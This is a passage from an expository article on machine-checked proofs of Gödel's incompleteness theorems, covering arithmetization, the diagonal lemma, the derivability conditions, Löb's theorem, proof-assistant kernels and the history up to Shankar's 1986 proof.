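# Machine-Checked Proofs of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and the Cost of Arithmetization

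## The two theorems and what it means to check them by machine

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic, dating from 1931, about formal theories. A formal theory consists of a language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference, all specified exactly enough that a machine can decide whether a given text is a proof. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if it proves one of the two for every sentence of its language. Roughly, the first theorem is that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic is never complete, and the second is that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency.

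Since 1986, several people have written proofs of these theorems that a computer checks step by step. Paulson (2021), in *Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems matter?*, calls the earliest, by Natarajan Shankar, the first deep and substantial mathematical proof to be checked by machine. The program that does the checking is a proof assistant, and to mechanize a proof is to write it in a form that a proof assistant accepts. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), who worked in the proof assistant Lean, reserve the word "mechanize" for this in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*. They avoid the more common "formalize" because logicians already use it to mean expressing mathematics inside a formal theory. A mechanized proof of the second theorem involves both activities, which are easy to confuse.

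### The statements and their hypotheses

Saitou and Noguchi mechanized the theorems in roughly this form.

*First incompleteness theorem.* Let T be a theory in the language of arithmetic whose axioms a mechanical procedure can recognize. If T is Σ1-sound and includes R0, a very weak theory of particular sums and products, then there is a sentence φ such that T proves neither φ nor ¬φ.

*Second incompleteness theorem.* Let T be a theory of the same kind. If T is consistent and includes IΣ1, a theory with a limited form of induction, then T does not prove Con(T), the sentence expressing that T proves no contradiction.

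Complete theories do exist, and the hypotheses of the first theorem have to keep them out. Suppose we drop the condition on the axioms and take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. The resulting theory is consistent and complete, but no program can list its axioms, so nobody could use it to check a proof. (A program that lists the axioms one by one is enough. Any theory with such a list also has an equivalent set of axioms that a program can recognize.)

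Incompleteness also depends on how much arithmetic a theory contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the standard exceptions: the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so is Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers with both operations. Tarski's version of Euclidean geometry is also complete, and an algorithm can settle every question in it, though slowly.

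Consistency is the obvious requirement, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence and is therefore trivially complete. Σ1-soundness is stronger. A Σ1 sentence asserts that some number passes a given finite check, and a Σ1-sound theory proves no false sentence of this kind. For example, suppose we add the axiom ¬Con(PA) to Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual theory of the whole numbers. If PA is consistent, then by the second theorem it does not prove Con(PA), so the enlarged theory is also consistent. But the new axiom is a false Σ1 sentence, because it asserts that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, and no number does. The enlarged theory also proves its own inconsistency. For this reason, Saitou and Noguchi assume Σ1-soundness to show that T does not prove ¬Con(T) either. For the first theorem, J. Barkley Rosser found in 1936 that consistency alone suffices if the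 sentence φ is more carefully chosen.

In both theorems, "unprovable" means unprovable in T. Adding the unprovable sentence to T as an axiom makes it provable in one line, but the new theory then has an unprovable sentence of its own. The second theorem doesn't make the consistency of arithmetic doubtful, since ordinary set theory easily proves Con(PA). As the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out, a proof of Con(T) inside T wouldn't be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory has such a proof too. The theorem does block David Hilbert's plan to justify strong theories by proving their consistency in weak ones. If set theory cannot prove its own consistency, then no weaker theory contained in it can prove it either.

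Incompleteness also does not make it hopeless to formalize mathematics. Mathematicians have formalized a great deal of it, and when the axioms cannot settle a statement, they can add further axioms to the proof assistant.

### Theories, numerals and codes

The language of arithmetic has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number", and symbols for addition and multiplication. Each number has a numeral, the term that names it. For example, the numeral for 2 is S(S(0)). Five theories recur in the mechanized proofs.

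| Theory | Axioms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Every correct sum and product of two numerals; n ≠ m for each pair of different numerals; for each n, a list of the numbers below n | 2+2=4 is itself an axiom |
| Q (Robinson arithmetic) | Seven general laws for S, + and ×; no induction | Proves x+0=x for all x, but not 0+x=x for all x |
| IΣ1 | Basic laws, with induction for Σ1 formulas | Proves that 2ˣ exists for every x |
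| PA (Peano arithmetic) | Basic laws, with induction for all formulas | Proves Con(IΣ1), which IΣ1 cannot |
| HF (hereditarily finite sets) | Laws for the empty set and for adding one member to a set, with induction | Proves that {{x},{x,y}} exists for all x and y |

Q proves 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 0+2=2 and every further instance of 0+x=x, but it does not prove the general law. Proving the general law takes induction, the principle that if φ(0) holds and φ(x) always implies φ(x+1), then φ(x) holds for all x. The first incompleteness theorem does not require T to prove general laws of this kind, but the standard proofs of the second do.

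Unlike the others, HF is about finite sets whose members are again such sets, all built from the empty set. Paulson (2021), in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, takes each number n to be the set {0, 1, …, n−1}, so that 2 is {0, 1}. HF and PA are equally strong, since each can interpret the other. HF is more practical because pairs and sequences take almost no work to define, while in PA one has to construct them from arithmetic.

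Formulas also come in grades. Checking "x is prime" is a bounded task, because only smaller numbers need to be tried as divisors. A Σ1 formula puts an unbounded "there is a number such that" in front of a bounded check, as in "there is an odd perfect number". If such a number exists, even R0 proves the sentence by working through the check for that number. If none exists, the search never ends. A Δ1 formula is equivalent both to a Σ1 formula and to the negation of one, so a search settles it either way. "x is prime" is Δ1, and so is "y is a proof of x" once proofs and formulas are coded as numbers.

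Formulas and proofs become numbers by coding. In a toy version, give the symbols 0, = and ¬ the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and use these as exponents of successive primes. The formula 0=0 then has the Gödel number 2¹·3²·5¹ = 90, and ¬0=0 has the Gödel number 2³·3¹·5²·7¹ = 4200. Putting a negation sign in front of a formula corresponds to an arithmetical function that takes 90 to 4200. Inside a formula, ⌜0=0⌝ stands for the numeral of 90, which is the symbol S written ninety times, followed by 0. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way, and "some number codes a proof of the formula with number x" becomes a Σ1 formula of arithmetic, Pr(x). Con(T) is then ¬Pr(⌜⊥⌝), where ⊥ is a fixed absurdity such as 0=1.

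Anyone who mechanizes the proof has to choose a specific coding and prove things about it, whereas a textbook reader can treat the choice as a detail, since any coding works if a machine can both encode and decode with it. Saitou and Noguchi complain that no choice is canonical and that each brings its own intricate combinatorics.

### 2+2=4, three times over

That two and two make four is, first of all, a fact about numbers. It is also a theorem of PA. In that role it is a string of symbols, S(S(0))+S(S(0)) = S(S(S(S(0)))), together with a derivation from the axioms x+0=x and x+S(y)=S(x+y). Writing 2 for S(S(0)), the derivation runs

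2+S(S(0)) = S(2+S(0)) = S(S(2+0)) = S(S(2)).

The third is the sentence Pr(⌜2+2=4⌝), which expresses in the language of PA that PA proves 2+2=4. It is about one enormous number, the Gödel number of the string 2+2=4. PA proves this sentence too, because the derivation of 2+2=4 also has a Gödel number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number encodes a proof.

A theory can prove that it proves a sentence without proving the sentence itself. PA does both for 2+2=4. The theory PA plus ¬Con(PA), however, proves that it proves 0=1 but does not prove 0=1.

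Paulson (2014), in *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, distinguishes the same three ways of proving a sentence and says the effort "increases hugely" from each to the next. He adds that one could argue the intrinsic difficulty stays the same and the extra work is bureaucracy. That seems right for 2+2=4, but a machine-checked proof can't skip the extra work.

In a mechanized proof, all of this happens inside a further system, the logic of the proof assistant. Logicians call the theory under study the object theory, and the theory they use to reason about it the metatheory. When Saitou and Noguchi prove something about PA, PA is the object theory and Lean is the metatheory. In Lean, 2+2=4 has a one-word proof, because Lean computes it. "PA proves 2+2=4" is a different Lean theorem, about strings and derivations that somebody first had to define. "PA proves Pr(⌜2+2=4⌝)"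 is a third, about derivations in PA concerning the codes of derivations in PA. Saitou and Noguchi say that working at this last level by purely syntactic means amounts to using a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system, and they call it "hardly practical".

Even the middle level is laborious. Paulson used the proof assistant Isabelle with HF as his object theory, and needed over 200 lines to derive the elementary properties of the subset relation within HF. These facts would be trivial in Isabelle's own set theory. The tools that make a proof assistant bearable to use are designed mainly for its own logic. They give some help with a calculus that the user has defined inside it, but Paulson still found his derivations in HF "long and all but incomprehensible".

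### What the kernel guarantees

The central part of a proof assistant is its kernel, described by ammkrn in *Type Checking in Lean 4* as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions of Lean's logic and check them. The rest of the system, including its automation and any language model that writes proofs for it, only produces candidate proofs. If the kernel accepts one, the stated theorem follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems it depends on.

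A Lean user can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword `sorry`, or declare a new axiom, and the editor may still show later theorems as proved. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends printing the axioms a theorem depends on, which should include none beyond the three standard ones. For proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI output, the manual recommends comparator, a stricter tool that compares the theorem with a trusted statement of it and can check the proof with several independently written kernels.

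In July 2026 the Lean developers fixed two kernel bugs that allowed a malicious program to get a proof of any statement accepted. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and comparator was immune to it, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The second bug got past comparator as well, but the independent checker nanoda did not share it, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). It was discovered through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that contained no visible gap. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* says it was fixed one hour after the report. These bugs are a reason to use more than one kernel. They give little reason to doubt a proof of Gödel's theorems by people who were not trying to cheat, since each exploit took a program built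 to deceive the kernel. The manual also lists the soundness of Lean's logic itself among the assumptions that remain. By the second theorem, if that logic is consistent, no proof inside Lean can establish that it is.

The larger risk is that the kernel has checked a correct proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ+bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. It is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³+0³=0³. There a false statement at least blocks any proof of itself. A true statement of something weaker blocks nothing. Among 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

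To trust a machine-checked proof of the first theorem, a reader must inspect the definitions of formula, derivation and theory, and the exact hypotheses. The second theorem requires more reading, because its statement mentions Con(T) and so contains the whole definition of provability inside the object theory, which Paulson compares to a computer program many pages long. Even a definition that picks out the right formulas can make the second theorem false. For the first theorem, Rosser redefined "x is provable" as "x has a proof, and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation". If T is consistent, the same formulas are provable in both senses. But under Rosser's definition T can prove Con(T), the statement that ⊥ is not provable. T has a proof of ¬⊥ with some code k, so a proof of ⊥ would count only if its code were at most k. There are finitely many such numbers, and T can prove, case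 by case, that none of them codes a proof of ⊥.

A bad definition can also leave the theorem true but worthless. The usual proof requires only that Pr satisfy three general laws, the derivability conditions, and *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets as an exercise that the formula "x codes a sentence" satisfies all three. If this formula replaces Pr, the theorem becomes the claim that T cannot prove that ⊥ is not a sentence. Any kernel would accept this, and only a reader who reads the definition will notice that it has nothing to do with consistency.

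### A page of argument

The same textbook chapter proves the second theorem in thirteen short numbered lines, assuming the derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma, which supplies a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. It argues for two of the conditions in a paragraph each. For the remaining one, it refers the reader elsewhere for what it calls "about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering".

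Paulson's proof of both theorems in Isabelle takes just under 12,400 lines, and mechanized proofs in general run to thousands or tens of thousands. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) calls the ratio of formal to human proof length the de Bruijn factor. Paulson's factor is over 900 if the human proof is counted as only the thirteen lines, and about 25 if the dozen missing pages are included at forty lines a page. Even 25 is a lot for an argument that a student can learn in an afternoon. This raises the questions of what the extra lines are for and whether everyone who wants the theorem has to write them.

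## The proof on paper and the work it leaves out, 1931 to 1955

The logician Peter Smith separates the "simple but profound" proof of the first theorem from the "mostly tedious" work of checking that a particular theory meets its conditions. The proof of the second theorem divides in the same way, and most of the extra lines in a mechanized proof do this checking.

### The diagonal lemma

For every formula θ(x), the lemma supplies a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ θ(⌜G⌝). Under the usual codings, G cannot contain the numeral of its own Gödel number, because that numeral is longer than G itself. In the earlier toy coding, for example, 0=0 has three symbols, but the numeral of its Gödel number has 91. G instead contains a description of a calculation whose result is G's Gödel number.

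The calculation substitutes the numeral of n for the variable x in the formula with Gödel number n, and d(n) is the Gödel number of the result. A machine can compute d. Suppose T has a formula D(x,y) that represents d, meaning that for each n, T proves that d(n) is the only y with D(n,y). The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* then takes four steps.

1. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y (D(x,y) ∧ θ(y)). In words: the result of the calculation for x has the property θ.
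2. Let k be the Gödel number of B(x), and let G be the sentence B(k).
3. To calculate d(k), put the numeral of k in place of x in B(x). This gives G, so d(k) is ⌜G⌝.
4. T proves that ⌜G⌝ is the only y with D(k,y). Since G is the sentence ∃y (D(k,y) ∧ θ(y)), T proves G ↔ θ(⌜G⌝).

Step 4 requires T to prove both the value of the result and that the result is unique. Otherwise, T could not rule out that G holds because of some other value of y.

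The lemma only makes G and θ(⌜G⌝) provably equivalent; they are different sentences with different Gödel numbers. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking literally the common description of G as saying of itself that it has the property θ. Gödel proved only the case he needed, in which θ(x) is ¬Pr(x). The general lemma apparently goes back to Rudolf Carnap in 1934.

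### The first theorem and Rosser's trick

The notation □φ abbreviates Pr(⌜φ⌝), the sentence expressing that T proves φ. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬Pr(x), gives a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose T proves G. The proof can be verified by calculation in T, so T proves □G. But T also proves ¬□G, because ¬□G is equivalent to G. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

Suppose instead that T proves ¬G. Then it also proves □G. If T is consistent, this Σ1 sentence is false, since we have shown that T does not prove G. A Σ1-sound theory proves no false Σ1 sentence, so it does not prove ¬G either, and the first theorem follows. Gödel assumed ω-consistency, a stronger property that can be defined without the notion of truth. It requires that T never prove that some number has a property while also refuting this for 0, 1, 2 and so on.

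Rosser's trick requires only that the theory T be consistent. His sentence R is equivalent in T to the statement that for every number that codes a proof of R, some smaller number codes a proof of ¬R.

If T proves R, some number p codes the proof, and no number codes a proof of ¬R. Only finitely many numbers are below p, so T can prove that none of them codes a proof of ¬R. So T proves that R has a proof with no smaller proof of ¬R. R is equivalent in T to the negation of that statement, so T also proves ¬R, which is impossible.

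If T proves ¬R, some number q codes the proof, and no number codes a proof of R. T can check the numbers up to q, so it proves that any proof of R would have a code above q. T therefore proves that for any proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code, namely q. R is equivalent to this statement, so T proves R, which is again impossible.

Rosser's argument uses two facts about order that Gödel's does not: the only numbers below p are 0, 1, …, p−1, and every number is either at most q or greater than q. Robinson arithmetic Q proves both. Popescu and Traytel, in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, identify these facts as the additional requirements of Rosser's version. They also point out that his version makes the easy half of Gödel's proof harder, because showing that R is unprovable takes a search through proofs, whereas showing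 the same for G took a few lines.

### The second theorem and Löb's theorem

These are the derivability conditions, for all sentences φ and ψ:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

With them, a single derivation yields both the second theorem and a generalization that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ→φ, then T proves φ. Every line in the table is a theorem of T.

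| Line | Second theorem | Löb's theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G ↔ (□G→⊥) | L ↔ (□L→φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(G→(□G→⊥)) | □(L→(□L→φ)) | Line 1, D1 |
| 3 | □G → □(□G→⊥) | □L → □(□L→φ) | Line 2, D2 |
| 4 | □G → (□□G→□⊥) | □L → (□□L→□φ) | Line 3, D2 |
| 5 | □G → □□G | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 6 | □G → □⊥ | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □⊥ → ⊥ | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 8 | □G → ⊥ | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
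| 9 | G | L | Lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □G | □L | Line 9, D1 |
| 11 | ⊥ | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

G is the same sentence as before, since ¬□G means □G→⊥. Similarly, Con(T) is ¬□⊥, which means □⊥→⊥. Line 7 of the second column is therefore the assumption that T proves its own consistency, and by line 11 T is then inconsistent, so the second incompleteness theorem is Löb's theorem for φ = ⊥.

Lines 1 to 6 repeat, inside T, the proof of the first half of the first theorem, which states that if T proves G, then T is inconsistent. The original argument used D1 to go from a proof of G to a proof of □G. Line 5 is the same step inside T, and it is the only line that uses D3.

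It also follows that a consistent T cannot prove, for any sentence φ, that φ is unprovable in T. Since T proves ⊥→φ, it also proves □⊥→□φ by D1 and D2. If T proved ¬□φ, it would therefore prove ¬□⊥, which is Con(T).

Löb's theorem is more surprising. It states that T proves □φ→φ only if T proves φ. Since □φ→φ expresses only that φ is true if T proves it, one might expect a sensible theory to prove it for every φ. T does not prove G, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, and the theorem grew out of Leon Henkin's question in 1952 about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. T proves □H→H, so by Löb's theorem it also proves H. Löb credited the general theorem to an anonymous referee of the paper, who was Henkin according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

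### Why sequences come first

All of this assumed that T has suitable formulas for substitution and for proofs. For the first theorem, a formula is suitable if it represents the intended relation or function in T. A formula represents a relation if T proves it for all numbers that stand in the relation and refutes it for all that do not. For example, x+x=y represents "y is twice x", because T proves every true instance, such as 2+2=4, and refutes every false one, such as 2+2=5. For a function, T must also prove that each value is unique, a condition the diagonal lemma uses.

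In every consistent formal theory that contains Q, the representable relations are exactly those that a machine can decide. A textbook can therefore just remark that a machine can obviously decide whether y is a proof of x. Paulson notes that many authors simplify the coding by repeatedly appealing to Church's thesis, the principle that whatever people can calculate by a fixed method, a program can calculate too. A proof assistant does not accept such an appeal, so someone has to write the program or the formula and prove it correct.

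The first difficulty is that a proof is a sequence of formulas and a formula is a sequence of symbols, but the language of arithmetic has no symbols for sequences. The toy coding stores a sequence in the exponents of successive primes, but the language has no symbol for exponentiation either. We could define 2ˣ = y by saying that some sequence starts with 1, doubles at each step and reaches y after x steps, but this would be circular because the coding of sequences already uses exponentiation.

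Gödel broke the circle with a function built from remainders, now called the beta function:

β(c,d,i) = c mod (1+(i+1)d).

Here c mod m is the remainder when m divides c. Two numbers c and d code the sequence β(c,d,0), β(c,d,1), and so on, to whatever length is needed. For example, c=7 and d=2 code the sequence (1,2), because the divisors are 1+2=3 and 1+4=5, and 7 mod 3 = 1 and 7 mod 5 = 2. To code (1,2,4), we can keep d=2, which makes the next divisor 7, and change c to 67. Then 67 mod 3 = 1, 67 mod 5 = 2 and 67 mod 7 = 4. The numbers 67 and 2 are therefore a certificate that 2²=4, since they code a sequence that starts with 1, doubles twice and ends with 4. T can verify this using only addition and multiplication, because "the remainder is r" means that r is less than the divisor m and that c = q·m+r for some q.

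Every finite sequence has a code of this kind. Choose a number s at least as large as the length of the sequence and each of its entries, and let d be s!, the product of the numbers from 1 to s. No two of the divisors then share a prime factor. If a prime p divided both 1+(i+1)d and 1+(j+1)d, it would divide their difference (i−j)d, and hence either d or i−j. But i−j is smaller than s, so any prime that divides it also divides s!, which is d. Either way p divides d, and since it also divides 1+(i+1)d, it divides 1, which is impossible. The Chinese remainder theorem states that if no two divisors share a factor, some number c leaves any remainders we like, as long as each is smaller than its divisor. (In the last example s=4 would have given d=24, but 2 happens to work.)

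For the first theorem, this argument can stay in the metatheory. It establishes that codes exist, and T only has to verify calculations with particular ones. The second theorem requires more, because T itself must prove that if a sequence has a code, so does any sequence that extends it by one entry. This proof cannot start with s!, since the definition of s! already uses a sequence. Instead, T proves by induction that for every s, some positive number is divisible by everything from 1 to s: if m works for s, then m·(s+1) works for s+1. T must then prove as much of the Chinese remainder theorem as the coding needs. Paulson avoided all this by coding with sets.

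### From sequences to proofs

With sequences available, one can define the rest of the syntax. Each definition depends on earlier ones.

1. A number codes a term if it is the last entry of a sequence in which every entry codes 0 or a variable, or comes from earlier entries by S, + or ×.
2. A number codes a formula if it is the last entry of a similar sequence, which starts from equations between terms and continues with connectives and quantifiers.
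3. Substitution takes two sequences side by side. One builds up the original formula, and the other builds up the same formula with the new term in place of the variable. The definition must also prevent a quantifier from capturing a variable of the new term. For example, putting y for x in ∃y (y≠x) would turn a truth into the falsehood ∃y (y≠y).
4. The axioms include those of logic and those of T. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula φ(x), and to recognize one it is necessary to find φ(0) and φ(x+1) inside it, which takes substitution.
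5. A number codes a proof if it codes a sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier entries by a rule of inference.

Pr(x) is then the formula "some number codes a proof that ends in x". None of the steps is deep, but the definitions contain many quantifiers, mostly of the form "there is a sequence such that". For the proof relation to be Δ1 in the obvious way, each of these quantifiers needs an explicit bound and a proof that the bound is large enough.

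Gödel used bounded definitions throughout to avoid writing out derivations in T. T can decide any bounded statement about particular numbers by calculation, so once the definitions are bounded, a general theorem guarantees that the derivations exist. But Paulson explains that proving that a bound suffices can be very complicated, because it depends on how fast the codes grow. In *The Logic of Provability* (1993), a standard reference, George Boolos devotes more than a page to what he calls a "grisly" proof of one bound, for the coding of terms.

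The "there is" quantifiers can also be left unbounded. The definitions are then only Σ1, so T proves their true instances but need not refute the false ones. This makes some derivations inside T unavoidable. For example, T has to prove that substitution has only one result, which was the uniqueness step in the diagonal lemma.

### What each condition costs

D1 is about proofs that actually exist. If a particular number n codes a proof of φ, T can verify this by calculation, as PA did for 2+2=4, and so T proves that such a number exists. *The Unprovability of Consistency* rightly calls this condition easy, as long as the proof relation is already representable.

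A slightly more general fact, Σ1-completeness, serves the same purpose. T is Σ1-complete if it proves every true Σ1 sentence, and even R0 has this property. The proof is by induction on the structure of the sentence. T proves true equations between numerals by calculation. It proves "A and B" by proving both, and "A or B" by proving whichever is true. If a sentence of the form "there is a y such that…" is true, some particular number makes it true, and T proves the sentence for that number. T proves a sentence of the form "for every y below 5, …" by cases, one for each of the five numbers. This is all ordinary reasoning in the metatheory, where the proof assistant's whole library is available.

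D2 looks just as easy. Given a proof of φ→ψ and a proof of φ, write one after the other and add ψ as a last line. But T has to prove an implication here, and there may be no proof of φ to inspect. It must therefore reason about arbitrary numbers y and z: if y codes a proof of φ→ψ and z codes a proof of φ, then some w codes the entries of y, followed by those of z, followed by ψ. This takes a general theorem of T that any two sequences have a concatenation, proved by induction on the length of the second. T also has to prove that an entry justified in y or z is still justified in w. Q has no induction to carry this out, and it is one of the reasons why the standard proofs of the second theorem start from IΣ1 or something like it. (There is a version of the theorem for Q, but logicians have disputed whether the sentence in question really expresses consistency in so weak a theory.)

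D3 is D1 formalized in T. For D1, we could take a number n that codes a proof of φ and verify this in T by calculation. For D3, there may be no such number. When φ is ⊥, for instance, T must prove that if it proves a contradiction, then it also proves that it does, but if T is consistent, no proof of a contradiction exists. The argument in T starts instead from a variable y and the hypothesis that y codes a proof of φ. It must then show that T proves the sentence obtained from "y codes a proof of φ" by replacing y with the numeral for its value. The usual method is to prove in T that T is Σ1-complete.

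### The proof of D3

The first problem is how to state what T should prove. Consider the formula "x is even", ∃z (z+z=x). In the metatheory we can show that for each even number n, T proves "n is even". For T to prove this about itself, we need a statement that begins "for every x, if x is even, then there is a proof of…". The statement must continue with the sentence that contains the numeral of x, such as "0 is even" when x is 0 or "2 is even" when x is 2.

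The formula Pr(⌜x is even⌝) does not express this. It contains one fixed number, the code of a formula with a free variable, and expresses that T proves "x is even" for arbitrary x. Logicians write a dot over the variable for the intended meaning. ẋ stands for the numeral of x, so ⌜φ(ẋ)⌝ is the code of φ with the numeral of x put in, and this code changes with x. T can define it step by step: the numeral of 0 is 0, and the numeral of x+1 is S applied to the numeral of x. The statement to prove, for every Σ1 formula φ, is then

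φ(x) → Pr(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝).

With more variables, each gets its own dot. D3 concerns only sentences, but its proof needs the version with variables, because the argument works through the parts of a formula, and the parts of a sentence usually have free variables. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) confirms that the standard proof of D3 usually uses this stronger statement.

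It helps to simplify φ first. An equation such as x·x+y=z becomes "there is a u with x·x=u and u+y=z", so that each equation contains only one operation. To remove negations, x≠y becomes "x<y or y<x", and x<y in turn becomes "there is a z with x+S(z)=y". T proves that the simplified formula is equivalent to the original, so D1 and D2 turn a proof of either into a proof of the other. The simplified formula is built from simple equations using "and", "or", "there is" and "for every y below z", and the induction on formulas has a case for each of these.

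*Equations.* T proves x+y=z → Pr(⌜ẋ+ẏ=ż⌝) by induction on y. If y is 0, then z is x, and substituting the numeral for x in the axiom x+0=x adds one line and gives a proof of ẋ+0=ẋ for every x. Suppose there is a proof of ẋ+ẏ=ż, where z is x+y. The axiom x+S(y)=S(x+y) extends it to a proof of ẋ+S(ẏ)=S(ż). Since S(ẏ) is the numeral of y+1 and S(ż) is the numeral of z+1, this is the required proof for y+1. Multiplication is similar and uses the result for addition.

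D2 lets us combine proofs of A and B into a proof of "A and B". A proof of either A or B extends to a proof of "A or B".

As an example of a "there is" statement, suppose that x is even, so that z+z=x for some z. The case of equations gives a proof of ż+ż=ẋ. One more line of logic gives a proof of "there is a z with z+z=ẋ", which is the statement that ẋ is even.

For a formula of the form "φ(y) for every y below z", suppose that the formula holds. In the metatheory we would go through the cases one at a time, but here z is a variable, so the number of cases is not fixed. T therefore uses induction again to prove that, for each w up to z, there is a proof of "φ(y) for every y below ẇ". When w is 0, there is nothing to check. To get from w to w+1, we combine the proof for w, the proof of φ(ẇ) that the induction on formulas provides, and the fact that a number below w+1 is either below w or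 equal to w.

The proof uses induction on the structure of φ in the metatheory and induction on numbers inside T. The inductions on numbers must be carried out using T's own axioms and rules. They apply to statements of the form "there is a proof of…", which are Σ1, so IΣ1 has enough induction.

Pr(x) is a Σ1 formula, so we may take it as φ. This gives Pr(x) → Pr(⌜Pr(ẋ)⌝), and substituting ⌜ψ⌝ for x gives □ψ → □□ψ, which is D3. This derivation is short only because the general theorem covers every Σ1 formula, however long. Applying the theorem requires a proof that Pr is Σ1, which depends on every definition used to build Pr.

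The dotted variables raise a further complication, because the language of arithmetic has no symbol for the function that takes x to the code of its numeral. T has to use a formula Num(x,u) instead, meaning "u codes the numeral of x". Boolos and Stanisław Świerczkowski, whose detailed proof Paulson was mechanizing, both treat the dotted variable as an abbreviation that can be expanded with such a formula. Paulson found that this method fails if followed literally, because it leaves x itself inside the coded formula, and x could be any number, including the code of the variable y. T then cannot prove that a later substitution for y leaves that part of the formula unchanged.

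The correct version puts a new variable u into the coded formula and keeps Num(x,u) outside, as a hypothesis. Then u must code a numeral, and since numerals contain no variables, later substitutions do not affect it. Paulson considers this version simpler. The mistake, made by two careful authors, affected the explanation but not the theorem, and it came to light when someone had to carry out the step in every detail.

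### From Gödel's sketch to Löb's conditions

Gödel announced the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. John von Neumann was in the audience, and in November he wrote to Gödel that he had found a remarkable corollary, the unprovability of consistency. By then Gödel had found it too and had sent off a paper containing both theorems, which came out in January 1931. In it he proved the first theorem in detail, but for the second he only explained that one could formalize the proof of the first inside the theory. The paper's title ends with the numeral I, and Gödel promised a detailed proof of the second theorem in a sequel, which never appeared (Kurahashi 2019, *A note on derivability conditions*).

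David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first full proof in 1939, in the second volume of their *Grundlagen der Mathematik*, which Bernays mainly wrote. Their conditions on Pr differ from the modern ones. The most laborious is that T proves

f(x)=0 → Pr(⌜f(ẋ)=0⌝)

for every primitive recursive function f, roughly one that a program can compute using only loops whose length is known in advance. This is already the dotted statement, for equations instead of Σ1 formulas. It leads to D3 because one can write "y codes a proof of φ" as an equation f(y)=0. D2 also goes back to Hilbert and Bernays, and Löb introduced D3 in 1955. The general statement for Σ1 formulas came from Solomon Feferman.

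Löb's list is easier to use than the older one, and for the usual provability predicates it also requires less. According to *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb* (2018), the standard provability predicate satisfies Löb's conditions in the very weak arithmetic S¹₂, but nobody knows whether it satisfies those of Hilbert and Bernays there. So although the long induction is the standard way to prove D3, a theory may have D3 without everything the induction would prove.

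The two lists don't yield quite the same theorem either. Kurahashi distinguishes three sentences that could express the consistency of T:

- T never proves both a formula and its negation.
- T does not prove ⊥.
- There is a formula that T does not prove.

The three consistency statements are equivalent in the metatheory. Inside T, D1 is enough to prove that each implies the next, but not the converse. The Hilbert–Bernays conditions make the first statement unprovable, and D1 to D3 make the second unprovable. Gödel stated the theorem for the third, which is the weakest and so the hardest to show unprovable. Kurahashi constructs predicates for which neither list of conditions is enough to make the third unprovable. The difference disappears with the usual definition of Pr because that definition satisfies stronger conditions, which quantify over formulas inside T. The difference matters when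 proving the second theorem from the conditions alone.

Textbooks still abbreviate the long part of the proof. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) says of D3 only that one can check that the proof of Σ1-completeness formalizes in T, and refers readers to another textbook, by Wolfgang Rautenberg, for the details. *The Unprovability of Consistency* refers readers to Boolos, who described his proofs as "incomplete" and "irremediably messy".

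## The first machine-checked proof: Shankar and the Boyer–Moore prover, 1986

Natarajan Shankar mechanized the first theorem as a doctoral student. His thesis, *Proof-Checking Metamathematics*, dates from 1986 (University of Texas at Austin, *Ph. D. Students*), and his supervisor was J Moore, coauthor of the program that checked the proof. He later published a version as a book, *Metamathematics, Machines, and Goedel's Proof* (1994), which also covers the Church–Rosser theorem, a result about simplifying expressions in different orders. John McCarthy (1988), the inventor of Lisp, called these two results together the most ambitious and successful computer-checked proof up to then. McCarthy was writing on behalf of a member of his own research group, but Paulson, who had no such tie, rates the proof just as highly.

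### A logic of Lisp functions

Robert Boyer and Moore had been developing their prover, later called Nqthm, since the early 1970s. Its logic is a theory of finite data: integers, symbols and ordered pairs, from which one builds lists. The notation is close to that of Lisp, a programming language whose programs and data are both nested lists. As an example, Boyer and Moore (1990), in *A Theorem Prover for a Computational Logic*, define a function APP that joins two lists:

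- If X is empty, (APP X Y) is Y.
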